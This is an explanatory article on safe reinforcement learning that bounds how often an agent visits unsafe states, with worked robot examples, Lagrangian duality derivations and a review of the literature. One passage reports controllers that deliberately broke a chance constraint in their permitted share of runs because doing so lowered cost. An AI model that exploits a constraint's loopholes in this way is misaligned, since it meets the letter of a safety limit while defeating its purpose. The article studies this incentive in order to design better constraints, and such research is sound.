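# Keeping reinforcement learning agents out of unsafe regions by bounding how often they visit states

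## What a bound on state visits is and where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A bound on state visits is a limit that the designer sets in advance on how often the trained agent may be in a given situation, or state. If a delivery robot must cross a room with a patch of wet floor in the middle and earns reward only for speed, it will learn to drive straight over the patch, because that is the shortest way.

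The usual remedy is to subtract some reward for every step on the patch, but choosing how much is difficult. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the straight route takes 8 steps with 2 of them on the patch, and the way round takes 14. With an extra penalty of 2 points per wet step, the straight route loses 12 points, so the robot still crosses the patch. Any penalty above 3 sends it round, but if someone moves a sofa and the detour grows to 20 steps, the penalty has to exceed 6. A very large penalty can make the robot too cautious. If each step beside the patch carries a 1 in 100 chance of slipping onto it, a penalty of 1,000 adds an expected loss of 10 points to every such step, and the robot will take almost ten extra steps to avoid a single dry square.

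De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, leave the reward simple because, they say, tuning it by hand for one region is slow and can spoil behaviour in others. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that hand-made cost functions rest on engineering intuition and need fresh tuning for each environment. With a bound, the designer states a frequency ("at most 5% of the time on the patch"), and training learns the size of the penalty, called the multiplier.

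### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the agent is in a state s (for the robot, its square on the floor) and takes an action a (a move to a neighbouring square). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a numerical reward r. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

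The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later time steps count less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The return is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the agent's policy. The Q function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

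### Two ways to count visits

Write Pr(sₜ = s) for the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. The unnormalised density of s is the discounted expected number of visits:

ρ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), with t running from 0 to infinity.

The visitation density is the same quantity on a scale where all the states together sum to 1:

d(s) = (1−γ) ρ(s).

The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1−γ), so the unnormalised densities do too. This sum is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

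Both numbers can also be understood without discounting. If a run ends with probability 1−γ after every time step, then ρ(s) is the expected number of visits to s before the run ends, and d(s) is the probability that the run ends with the agent in s. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) similarly describes the density as what remains after averaging out time with a geometric distribution, which is the distribution of the length of such a run.

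A visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival by a move, and this gives the flow equation. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s, and let Pπ(s′→s) be the probability that one step under policy π leads from s′ to s. Then

ρ(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′) Pπ(s′→s),

d(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′) Pπ(s′→s),

where the sums run over all states s′, including s itself if the agent can stay put. The two equations differ only in the factor 1−γ on the starts.

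A chain of two states is small enough to solve by hand. Let F be the dry floor and H the hazardous patch. The robot starts on F. From F it moves onto the patch with probability p = 0.2 and otherwise stays on the floor; from H it always steps off. With γ = 0.9 the flow equation for the patch has no start term, since no run begins there:

d(H) = 0.9 × 0.2 × d(F) = 0.18 d(F).

The two densities sum to 1, so d(F) = 1/1.18 ≈ 0.847 and d(H) ≈ 0.153. A run lasts ten time steps on average, so multiplying by 10 gives ρ(F) ≈ 8.47 and ρ(H) ≈ 1.53. On average, the robot spends about one and a half time steps per run on the patch.

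### The bounded problem

A constrained MDP is a decision problem in which the agent maximises its return while one or more expected costs stay under set limits. Each cost works like a second reward signal: it assigns a number to every step, and the discounted expected sum of those numbers must not exceed the limit. Density bounds put the limit on the visits themselves. With b(s) for the limit on state s, the problem is:

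maximise the return over all policies π, subject to d(s) ≤ b(s) for every state s.

States the designer does not care about get b(s) = 1, which restricts nothing. Qin and colleagues also allow lower bounds for states the agent has to visit often enough, as do De Cooman and Suykens.

In the two-state chain, a limit of 0.05 on the patch requires 0.9p/(1 + 0.9p) ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most about 0.058. Suppose each visit to the patch gives a reward of 1 point, so a policy that never steps on it has a return of 0. Without the limit, the best policy steps onto the patch at every chance (p = 1) and has a return of about 4.74. With the limit, the best policy has p ≈ 0.058 and a return of 0.5.

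These figures show two features of bounded problems. The best policy is random, although an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. The best policy also uses the whole allowance. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this happens whenever there is a single limit and every policy that would be optimal without the limit breaks it. If the best permitted policy stayed below the limit, we could mix its densities with a small share of those of the best unrestricted policy. Some policy has exactly the mixed densities. It earns more and, if the share is small enough, still respects the limit, so the original policy could not have been the best permitted one. A designer who sets a limit of 5% should therefore expect the agent to reach it when the hazard lies on a profitable route.

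As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, an ordinary MDP has a single policy that is best from every starting distribution. A bounded problem may not have one, because the starting distribution enters the flow equation. If every run of the two-state chain began on the patch, d(H) would be at least 1−γ = 0.1 even for a robot that stepped off and never returned, so no policy could meet a limit of 0.05. A set of bounds is feasible if at least one policy can satisfy it, so this bound is infeasible.

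Going from one patch to a whole room is manageable because the problem becomes linear in the right variables. Let x(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in s and takes a. The average reward is then a weighted sum of the x(s,a), and the flow equation and every density bound are linear in them. We can recover the policy π(a|s) by dividing x(s,a) by the sum of x(s,·) over all actions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same structure for problems with a fixed number of steps. The densities that policies can produce form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each safety limit cuts off part of it, leaving another flat face. A standard linear programming solver can find the best point, but it needs the transition probabilities and a variable for every pair of state and action. A learning agent usually doesn't know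 the transition probabilities, and a robot with continuous position and speed has infinitely many such pairs.

If the cost is 1 in state s and 0 everywhere else, the expected discounted cost is exactly ρ(s), so a density bound on one state is equivalent to an ordinary cost limit, and six such limits can bound the densities in a patch of six squares. Qin and colleagues concede this for a single state, but reasonably object that limiting every state this way would need a separate cost and value function for each, and infinitely many in a continuous space. They also call the ordinary cost limit a special case of a density constraint. This is true only in a loose sense, because a cost limit restricts a weighted sum of densities over many states, which separate limits on single states cannot reproduce in general.

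### From occupation measures to DualCRL

The mathematics is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) worked out which visit frequencies (occupation measures) a policy can achieve and used this to turn the constrained problem into a linear program. An earlier journal article, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, had shown that a policy without memory of the past is sufficient for discounted problems with countably many states, which is why π(a|s) can depend on the present state alone.

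The same object also appears in control theory. In *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, Rantzer (2001) sought a way to prove that a physical system settles down. The classical method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path of the system, like the remaining cost of a journey. Rantzer instead used a density, which describes how thickly a substance would collect at each point if it appeared everywhere and flowed along the system's paths. He illustrates this with a freight problem in which three factories each ship one unit to a customer by the cheapest route. Adding up the costs of the three routes gives the same total as multiplying the traffic on each road by the cost of that road and summing over the roads.

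The same relation holds between value and visits in an MDP. The return equals the sum over states of μ(s)V(s), and also the sum of ρ(s) times the expected reward in s. In the two-state chain with p = 0.2 and 1 point per visit to the patch, solving for V gives V(F) ≈ 1.53, which equals the ρ(H) found above.

Using such a quantity as a safety limit is also an older idea than the recent papers suggest. *Controlled Markov chains with safety upper bound* (Arapostathis, Kumar and Tangirala, 2003) replaced the usual list of forbidden states with an upper limit on the probability of each state. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the example of rescue vehicles that search a disaster area and may not enter certain parts of it often. Both works limit the probability at each moment, which is stricter than a density bound. Since d(s) is a weighted average of Pr(sₜ = s) over time,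 a limit that holds at every moment also holds for d(s). But a policy can keep d(s) low and still have a high probability of being on the patch at one moment.

Chen and Ames (2019) connected the two lines of work in *Duality between density function and value function*. They proved that density and value are duals in both continuous control problems and MDPs. They then put upper limits on the density and solved the constrained problem by alternating between solving an ordinary control problem and updating the penalty. One of their examples steers a robot around a danger area. For MDPs, their method computes the density from the transition probabilities, so it needs a known model.

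Qin and colleagues removed that requirement in 2021 with DCRL (Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning), which estimates the density from the agent's own experience and uses standard learning algorithms to update the policy. They say they were the first to introduce the density-constrained problem. Given the work of 2003, 2015 and 2019, that claim holds for learning without a model, but not for the idea of limiting visits. De Cooman and Suykens followed with DualCRL, posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, which supports density bounds as well as ordinary cost limits, limits on how often the policy picks an action in a state, and penalties on abrupt changes.

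Work in control theory has also continued. *Navigation with Probabilistic Safety Constraints* (2022) uses Rantzer's densities to limit the time a system spends in an unsafe set on its way to a target. By 2026 the idea was common enough to serve as background. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which is about adapting an already trained agent, describes safety as giving little density to high-cost regions.

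### The same limit on different scales

These works measure state visits on different scales, sometimes using the same symbol for different quantities. The symbol ρ stands for the unnormalised density in DCRL and for the normalised one in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Chen and Ames replace the starting distribution with a supply, the rate at which new robots or vehicles enter each state. The total supply, written here as Φ, can be any positive number.

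| Work | Symbol | Densities sum to | A limit of 0.05 means, at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ames | ρ | Φ/(1−γ) | d(s) ≤ 0.005/Φ |
| Qin and colleagues | ρ | 1/(1−γ) | d(s) ≤ 0.005 |
| De Cooman and Suykens | d | 1 | d(s) ≤ 0.05 |

In the two-state chain, a limit of 0.05 on d(H) lets the robot step onto the patch with probability 0.058, while the same limit on ρ(H) allows only about 0.0056. At γ = 0.99, the two readings of a limit differ by a factor of 100. The two densities are easy to confuse. The course notes *Linear programming formulation*, for example, define the density with the factor 1−γ but then use it in a flow equation that is correct only without that factor. Anyone who copies a limit from one of these works into code written for another should first convert it with d(s) = (1−γ)ρ(s), and for Chen and Ames also divide by Φ.

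## Turning "stay out" into numbers

Once the scale is settled, a designer still has to turn "stay off the wet floor" into a numerical limit. That number depends on whether the limit applies to each state or to the whole hazard, what probability of entry is acceptable, and how much a late visit counts. Some limits are impossible for any policy to meet.

### One limit per state or one for the region

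The unsafe region U is the set of states that the designer marks as hazardous. The designer can give each state in U its own limit, or put one limit on the region total,

D(U) = Σ d(s), where the sum runs over all states s in U.

Limits on individual cells add up. Suppose the wet patch covers 100 cells of a fine grid and each cell has a limit of 0.001. Together, these limits let the robot spend up to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 of its discounted time on the patch. If someone refines the grid so that the patch covers 400 cells and keeps the same limit per cell, the allowance rises to 0.4.

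Dividing a total limit among the cells doesn't work well either. To hold the patch to 0.001 in all, each of the 100 cells would get a limit of 0.00001. A robot that enters only one corner cell, with a density of 0.0005, breaks that limit, but it could spend twice as much time in the patch without breaking it if it spread that time evenly over all the cells.

A region total is therefore the better choice when all of U is about equally dangerous. Separate limits make sense when each place has its own capacity. Qin and colleagues give the example of electric vehicles in Manhattan, where spare room at one charging station is no help at another.

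Limiting the region total gives an ordinary constrained MDP, so any algorithm for constrained MDPs applies. As with a single state, the indicator cost is 1 inside U and 0 elsewhere, and its expected discounted sum is D(U)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the limit D(U) ≤ 0.001 corresponds to a cost limit of 0.1, or a tenth of a discounted visit per run. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this cost with the sign reversed, requiring a minimum amount of time inside a safe set.

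Qin and colleagues argue that DCRL's bounds on every state are "more expressive" than cost limits, and that methods based on cost limits cannot solve the general density-constrained problem. With finitely many states, however, bounds on n states are n limits on indicator costs, each linear in the x(s,a), just as the region total is. The two formulations then differ only in how many inequalities they use.

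Per-state bounds cannot exactly express a limit on a region's total density. For a region of two cells, the limit d(1) + d(2) ≤ 0.1 allows a triangle of density pairs, while separate limits allow a rectangle. Limits of 0.1 on each cell let the total reach 0.2. Limits of 0.05 on each cell rule out a policy with a density of 0.08 in one cell and 0.01 in the other, even though its total of 0.09 is under the limit.

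Their objection about the number of value functions is stronger, but a method based on cost limits does not have to learn one for each cost. Paternain and colleagues add all the weighted costs into a single modified reward, so one Q function is enough to improve the policy. The method must still measure how far each limit is broken, and an estimate of the visitation density gives this for all states at once. DCRL is best understood as an efficient way to handle a very large number of cost limits, which is most useful in a continuous space.

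Learning with more limits can also take more data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves a guarantee in which the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of constraints. The paper assumes far fewer constraints than states, because people usually write constraints by hand, but setting one bound per state breaks that assumption. For the patch of 100 cells, the guarantee requires 100 times as many samples as it does for a single bound on the region's total. This is a worst-case figure, but it is another reason to prefer the total unless the separate limits mean something.

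### From a tolerated chance of entry to a limit

Safety requirements often come as probabilities, such as "at most 1% of runs may touch the patch in the first 100 steps". *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines a safe policy as one whose chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a bound δ. A designer who uses densities has to convert δ into a limit on D(U).

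Let H be the last step that matters. If a run first enters U at step τ, with τ no later than H, that visit alone adds γ^τ to the discounted count of visits, and γ^τ is at least γ^H. Runs that stay out add nothing or, if they enter after step H, a positive amount. Averaged over all runs, the discounted count D(U)/(1−γ) is therefore at least γ^H times the chance of entry:

P(enter U within H steps) ≤ D(U) / ((1−γ)γ^H).

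Paternain and colleagues proved this in an equivalent form. If the expected discounted number of visits to the unsafe region is at most δγ^H, the chance of entering it by step H is at most δ.

With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, γ^H is about 0.366 and the divisor is 0.00366. A seemingly strict region total of 0.001 then guarantees only that at most 27% of runs enter. To guarantee 1%, D(U) must be at most about 0.000037. The requirement becomes impractically strict when H is much longer than 1/(1−γ). For H = 1,000 at the same γ, a 1% guarantee needs a total of at most about 4 in a billion. Raising γ to 0.999 raises this limit to about 4 in a million, so the discount factor should suit the length of the run.

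A published threshold is worth rederiving before use. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the theorem but, apparently by mistake, multiplies δ by 1 − γ^H(1−γ), where the derivation gives γ^H(1−γ). Read as a limit on D(U), the printed version would allow almost 0.01 in the example above. A robot that touches the patch at step 100 in every run would pass, because its D(U) is only 0.0037.

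The inequality itself cannot be tightened without knowing more about the policy, because very different behaviours have the same region total. Each of these has a D(U) of about 0.001 at γ = 0.99:

| What the robot does | Share of runs | Chance of entry within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the patch once, at step 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Touches the patch once, at step 100 | 27% | 27% |
| Is stuck on the patch from the start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
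| Walks onto the patch at step 688 and stays | 100% | 0% |

The third robot is probably the best of the four if the hazard is a puddle, but if the hazard is a fire, one brief touch in 10% of runs may be far worse than the designer intended when choosing 0.001.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to change the model so that an agent that enters U stays there. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this, so the probability of being in U at step n equals the probability of having entered by step n. The change also simplifies the density limit, because a run that enters at step τ now contributes γ^τ to D(U). The chance of entry within H steps is therefore at most D(U)/γ^H, and a 1% guarantee needs D(U) ≤ 0.0037. This limit is 100 times larger than the one for the unchanged model because every entry now counts as a permanent stay. The two limits are equally strict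 for one-step visits, but the new one is more lenient for longer stays because their length no longer matters.

When every episode has the same length, the designer can also drop discounting. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, take episodes that run from step 0 to step T and require the average share of time in U to be at most δ/(T+1), so the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ. For T = 100 and δ = 1%, the maximum share is 0.000099. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if training discounts the steps but keeps this threshold, the guarantee weakens by an amount that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The corrected threshold is δγ^T(1−γ)/(1−γ^(T+1)), which is 0.000057 at γ = 0.99. Keeping 0.000099 would weaken the guarantee from 1% to 1.7%.

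All these conversions are conservative. A policy that meets the limit on visits also meets the limit on entries, but a policy that meets the limit on entries can exceed the limit on visits. If 1% of runs enter the unsafe region and each stays for 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.2, which is 20 times the permitted 0.01. Chen and colleagues prove that the best return under the visit limit is never higher than under a direct limit on entries. In their navigation task, a robot that had to avoid five obstacles generally achieved a higher return at the same level of safety when training penalised the chance of entry directly.

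In the lunar lander experiment, the lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 for a whole landing in at least 95% of attempts. It did so in 84.3% of attempts without any constraint, 89.0% with a limit on expected violations, and 93.3% and 95.3% with two methods that limit the probability itself. In theory, a policy that met the tightened visit limit would have been safe at least 95% of the time, so either training missed that limit or the experiment used a looser one. The tightened limit allows an average of 0.05 unsafe steps in a landing of up to 1,000 steps, which is a very small quantity to estimate and control.

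Limiting the chance of entry directly gives a harder problem than limiting expected cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, points out that a small expected cost can hide a real chance of an unsafe run. But it also explains that under the direct limit, the set of permitted policies is generally not convex, and a small error in the model can change whether a policy counts as safe.

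A limit on entries can also create a bad incentive, because once a run has entered U, nothing later in that run can make the violation worse. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found controllers that broke the constraint in their permitted share of runs because doing so lowered the cost. In its simplest environment, the average cost was 0.96 for unsafe runs and 16.38 for safe runs. The paper's remedy is to optimise only the performance of the safe runs. The changed model described above, in which the agent stays where it entered, can have the same problem if staying there has a low cost. A limit on visits partly avoids the problem, since every further step in U counts towards the limit.

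### Discounted visits or long-run averages

The robot that walks onto the patch at step 688 and never leaves stays within the limit because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts only 0.0066 times as much as a visit at step 0. This is acceptable if runs last a few hundred steps, but not if the robot works for weeks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) also uses long-run averages because discounting gives little weight to later events.

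The long-run average frequency of U is the expected share of the first n steps that the agent spends in U, in the limit as n grows. In the two-state chain with p = 0.2, the frequency of the patch is 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.167. The discounted density at γ = 0.9 was 0.153, slightly lower because every run starts on the dry floor.

A single passing visit does not affect this average. If the robot crosses the patch once on its way to a charging station and then stays at the station, its long-run frequency on the patch is 0. The average therefore suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as heat or wear, but not damage that a single contact can cause.

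Steady-state policy synthesis is the standard method for such limits. It looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose long-run frequencies lie within set intervals. Akshay and colleagues posed an early version of the problem in 2013, for models in which every policy keeps returning to every state. *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control* (Velasquez, 2019) dropped that assumption, added a reward and allowed an interval for any labelled set of states, which can directly limit the total frequency across a region.

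His example is a robot on a grid of 16 squares. It must spend at least 70% of its time on four squares with communication links and between 1% and 10% at a meeting point, and it must avoid three radioactive squares. Under the solution, the robot spends 70.97% of its time at the links, 1.79% at the meeting point and none on the radioactive squares.

The method solves a linear program much like the one for discounted densities. Its variables are the long-run shares of time for each state and action, and its balance condition is the flow equation with γ = 1 and no start term. Velasquez solved models with more than 10,000 states this way. To enforce a frequency of 0, he first deletes the unsafe states from the model, along with every state from which every policy leads to them. Otherwise, the agent could pass through an unsafe state and still have a long-run frequency of 0 there. A designer who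 wants the agent never to visit the unsafe states, and who knows the transition probabilities, should do the same.

The missing start term causes trouble when the agent can enter a set of states and never leave. Such a set is called a recurrent class if the agent keeps returning to every state in it. Suppose a robot is in a hall with one-way doors to two rooms. The linear program can put 90% of the time in room A, 10% in room B and none in the hall, since the robot only passes through. But the policy comes from dividing x(s,a) by the total for s, which is 0 in the hall, so the solution doesn't specify which door to choose. The robot might end up in room B half the time rather than 10%.

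*Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, by Atia, Beckus and colleagues, shows the same failure in a nine-state model. In the plan from an older linear program, the agent took one action 50% of the time, but under the resulting policy it took that action about 42% of the time. A safety limit that holds in the plan may therefore fail in practice.

Sometimes no policy of the form π(a|s) achieves the target frequencies. *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021) gives an example with two states, which we can think of as a ledge and a pit. On the ledge the robot can stay or jump into the pit, which it can never leave. The target is to spend half the time in each state. If the robot jumps with any fixed positive probability per step, it eventually lands in the pit for good, and the pit's frequency is 1. If it never jumps, the pit's frequency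 is 0. A robot can still achieve the target by tossing a coin at the first step and remembering the result. With discounting, a policy of the form π(a|s) is enough. At γ = 0.9, a robot that jumps with probability 1/9 per step has a density of exactly 0.5 in each state.

Atia and colleagues fix the linear program by adding variables for the chance of ending in each class. They also restrict the search to policies that use every available action with positive probability in the parts of the model that the agent cannot leave. This guarantees that the planned and actual frequencies agree, but the robot must sometimes take undesirable actions. Their longer article, *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020), loosens the restriction and adds limits on the expected number of visits to states that the agent only passes through. These limits are valuable for safety because a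 long-run average leaves out such visits.

Křetínský objects that the restriction to such policies is still severe. His linear program doesn't need it, and a policy with one bit of memory can meet the program's frequency limits as closely as desired. In *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents*, Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues (2025) report that the problem is efficiently solvable for one agent but computationally hard for several agents that share the frequency targets.

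Policies that randomize only once, at the start, deserve some suspicion because they can meet a limit on average while breaking it in individual runs. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) studies models in which every state is reachable from every other. It proves that one random draw at the start is enough for an optimal policy, and that with r binding limits the draw is between at most r+1 fixed policies. With a single limit of 10% on time in the unsafe region, the best policy could therefore spend one run in ten entirely inside the region and keep the rest out, which averages to 10%.

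### Checking that some policy can meet the limits

If the limits are infeasible, the multipliers grow without end, so it is worth checking them before training. The flow equation gives a quick test. Arrivals cannot be negative, so

d(s) ≥ (1−γ)μ(s),

and the region total is at least 1−γ times the probability of starting in U. If 5% of runs start there and γ = 0.99, D(U) cannot fall below 0.0005, which is over 13 times the 0.000037 needed for the 1% guarantee. A pendulum released at a random angle can easily start in the forbidden range. If the agent also needs k steps to get out, the lowest possible total rises to the start probability times 1−γᵏ. For 5% and ten steps, this is about 0.0048.

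De Cooman and Suykens note that, because the densities of all states sum to 1, the upper limits must sum to at least 1 and the lower limits to at most 1. They add that limits meeting this condition can still be infeasible. In the two-state chain with γ = 0.9, upper limits of 0.5 on the floor and 0.5 on the patch meet the condition, but no policy satisfies both limits. The robot always steps off the patch, so it spends at least 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526 of its discounted time on the floor. When the designer bounds only the unsafe region, every other state has an upper limit of 1, so the limits almost always meet the condition.

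Lower limits can conflict with upper ones in less obvious ways. Suppose the only way to a goal is through a wet doorway, and the robot can stay at the goal once it arrives. If it passes through the doorway at step τ, it adds γ^τ to the discounted visits there and at most γ^(τ+1)/(1−γ) to those at the goal. At γ = 0.99, the density at the goal is at most 99 times the density in the doorway. To spend 30% of the time at the goal, the robot needs a density of at least 0.003 in the doorway, so an upper limit of 0.001 there makes the problem infeasible. If the designer leaves out the lower limit, the problem is feasible again, but the robot may stay on the near side of the doorway and lose most of its reward.

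When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can test whether a limit on the region total D(U) is feasible. The program minimises D(U) subject to the flow equation, ignoring the reward. The result is the lowest total that any policy can reach, so a limit is feasible exactly when it is at or above that value.

Without a model, an ordinary training run can do the same job approximately. The agent receives −1 for every step in U and 0 elsewhere, so its return is −D(U)/(1−γ). If the best policy found has a return of −0.4 at γ = 0.99, a total of 0.004 is reachable. Lower totals may still be possible, because training may not have found the best policy.

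When no policy can meet all of the limits, the designer also needs to know which ones to relax. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents a solver that can identify them. In this case the solver's iterates do not converge, but the difference between successive iterates approaches a fixed vector, which is the smallest shift of the limits that would let some policy meet them all.

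A limit that is only just feasible is still a poor choice, because satisfying it exactly can take a lot of data. Wei and colleagues prove that, for long-run averages, the number of samples needed to satisfy a limit exactly grows in the worst case as 1/ζ², where ζ is the gap between the limit and the best value any policy can reach. Halving that gap therefore quadruples the worst-case number of samples.

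The margin for an upper limit on U cannot exceed the limit itself, so the factor 1/ζ² is at least a million at a limit of 0.001 and over 700 million at 0.000037. Accepting a small overshoot removes this factor, but the overshoot would have to be small compared with 0.000037, and achieving that precision takes about as much data. Real tasks may be easier than the worst case, but a designer who wants a 1% guarantee through D(U) alone should expect to need a lot of data, both to train the policy and to test it.

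## How a bound turns into a learned penalty

Suppose a robot chooses once, at the start, between a short route through the unsafe region U, with a reward of 8, and a long route around it, with a reward of 5. For simplicity, it collects the whole reward when it chooses. The short route enters U at step 1 and leaves at step 2, so with γ = 0.9, a robot that takes it with probability p has ρ(U) = 0.9p. If the designer limits ρ(U) to 0.09, p can be at most 0.1. The return, 8p + 5(1−p) = 5 + 3p, rises with p, so the best permitted policy takes the short route in one run out of ten and has a return of 5.3.

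No hand-set penalty makes this policy the single best choice. If each step in U costs c points, the short route is worth 8 − 0.9c. The robot always takes it when c is below 10/3 and never takes it when c is above 10/3. When c equals 10/3, both routes are worth 5, so any mix of them is equally good. This value of c is the bound's multiplier, and a general calculation gives the multiplier for any problem with finitely many states.

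### From visits to values

The calculation starts from the linear program over visits. It is tidiest with unnormalised densities, because the objective is then simply the return. Let y(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and let P(s′|s,a) be the probability that this action leads to s′. With ρmin(s) and ρmax(s) for the lower and upper bounds, the problem is:

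maximise Σ y(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to, for every state s,

ρ(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ y(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′),

ρmin(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρmax(s),

y(s,a) ≥ 0,

where ρ(s) is the sum of y(s,a) over all actions. The first condition is the flow equation.

To form the Lagrangian, we attach a multiplier to each condition and add the results to the objective. The flow equation for state s gets a multiplier V(s), which can have either sign because the condition is an equality. The upper bound gets σ₊(s) ≥ 0 and the lower bound gets σ₋(s) ≥ 0:

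𝓛 = Σ y(s,a) r(s,a)

  + Σ V(s) [μ(s) + γ Σ y(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) − ρ(s)]

  + Σ σ₊(s) [ρmax(s) − ρ(s)] + Σ σ₋(s) [ρ(s) − ρmin(s)].

If y meets every condition, the flow bracket is 0 and the brackets for the bounds are at least 0, so 𝓛 is at least the return. Maximising 𝓛 over all y ≥ 0, whether permitted or not, therefore gives a ceiling on the best permitted return. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimise this ceiling. In a linear program whose bounds can all be met, the lowest ceiling equals the best permitted return.

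Next, we collect everything that multiplies y(s,a). The flow term weights each move by V at the state where the move ends. Since the sum covers all moves, we can swap the names s and s′, so that every move starts in s and ends in s′. Qin and colleagues call this exchange the key step in their version of the proof. The Lagrangian becomes

𝓛 = Σ μ(s)V(s) + Σ σ₊(s)ρmax(s) − Σ σ₋(s)ρmin(s) + Σ y(s,a) [Q(s,a) − V(s)],

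with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

If Q(s,a) exceeded V(s) for some pair, 𝓛 would grow without limit as y(s,a) grew, and the ceiling would be infinite. Useful multipliers must therefore satisfy V(s) ≥ Q(s,a) for every pair. Where V(s) is strictly larger, the best y(s,a) is 0. The optimal policy takes only actions with Q(s,a) = V(s), so in every state it visits,

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).

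This is the Bellman optimality equation for an MDP with the original states, actions and transitions, but with reward r(s,a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s). The multiplier of the flow equation is therefore the value function of the best policy under this modified reward. Each upper bound adds a penalty σ₊(s) for every step in s, and each lower bound adds a bonus σ₋(s).

In states that the agent never visits, the linear program only requires V(s) to be at least as large as every Q(s,a), so V(s) can exceed the largest of them. De Cooman and Suykens rule this out by assuming that runs can start in any state, which makes every density positive.

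Without density bounds, the derivation is the duality that Chen and Ames proved for finite MDPs. Qin and colleagues extended it to Q functions by writing a flow equation for each state-action pair, so each equation's multiplier is Q(s,a) instead of V(s). All three papers call the value problem the primal and the density problem the dual. De Cooman and Suykens point out that work on constrained MDPs usually swaps these names.

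Normalising the densities leaves the multipliers unchanged if the objective becomes the average reward, because the factor 1−γ then scales both the objective and the bounds. A program that maximises the return but bounds d(s) has multipliers 1/(1−γ) times as large. In the two-route example, a linear programming solver would then give a multiplier of 33.3, but the penalty per step would still be 3.33.

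### How the penalty reaches neighbouring actions

The same penalty σ₊(s) appears in Q(s,a) for every action a available in s, so it cannot directly change their ranking. It affects the choice of action one step earlier, through V(s′). If an action in another state leads to s with probability q, lowering V(s) by σ₊(s) lowers that action's value by γqσ₊(s).

In the two-route example, V(U) falls from 0 to −3.33, so the value of choosing the short route falls from 8 to 8 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 5. The value of the start also falls from 8 to 5, but it can't fall further because the agent can still take the long route, which is worth 5. A penalty of 1,000 would lower the short route's value to −892, but the start would still be worth 5. The penalty spreads backwards from the hazard until it reaches a state where the agent has an alternative.

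When the agent can't rule out an accident, a large penalty also affects its behaviour in nearby states, as when the penalty of 1,000 kept the robot away from squares beside the wet patch. With a penalty of 3.33, a step with the same 1 in 100 chance of slipping lowers the expected reward by only 0.03 points. A multiplier no larger than the bound requires therefore disrupts nearby behaviour much less.

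De Cooman and Suykens found this pattern in a grid world with two unstable squares. Bounding the density of those squares also lowered the learned values of moves into them from neighbouring squares. Their method can also bound a state-action pair, and the penalty then applies only to that action. In the two-route example, limiting y(start, short) to 0.1 leads to the same policy, but the multiplier is 3 instead of 3.33 because the penalty now falls at step 0 and doesn't have to offset any discounting.

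### Only a binding bound changes the reward

At the optimum, 𝓛 equals the return. The bound terms in 𝓛 must then add up to 0, and since none of them is negative, each one is 0:

σ₊(s) [ρmax(s) − ρ(s)] = 0 and σ₋(s) [ρ(s) − ρmin(s)] = 0.

If the optimal policy stays strictly below an upper bound, that bound's multiplier is 0 and the reward in that state is unchanged. This property is called complementary slackness. A designer can therefore bound many states, and the final reward will change only in those where the policy reaches the bound.

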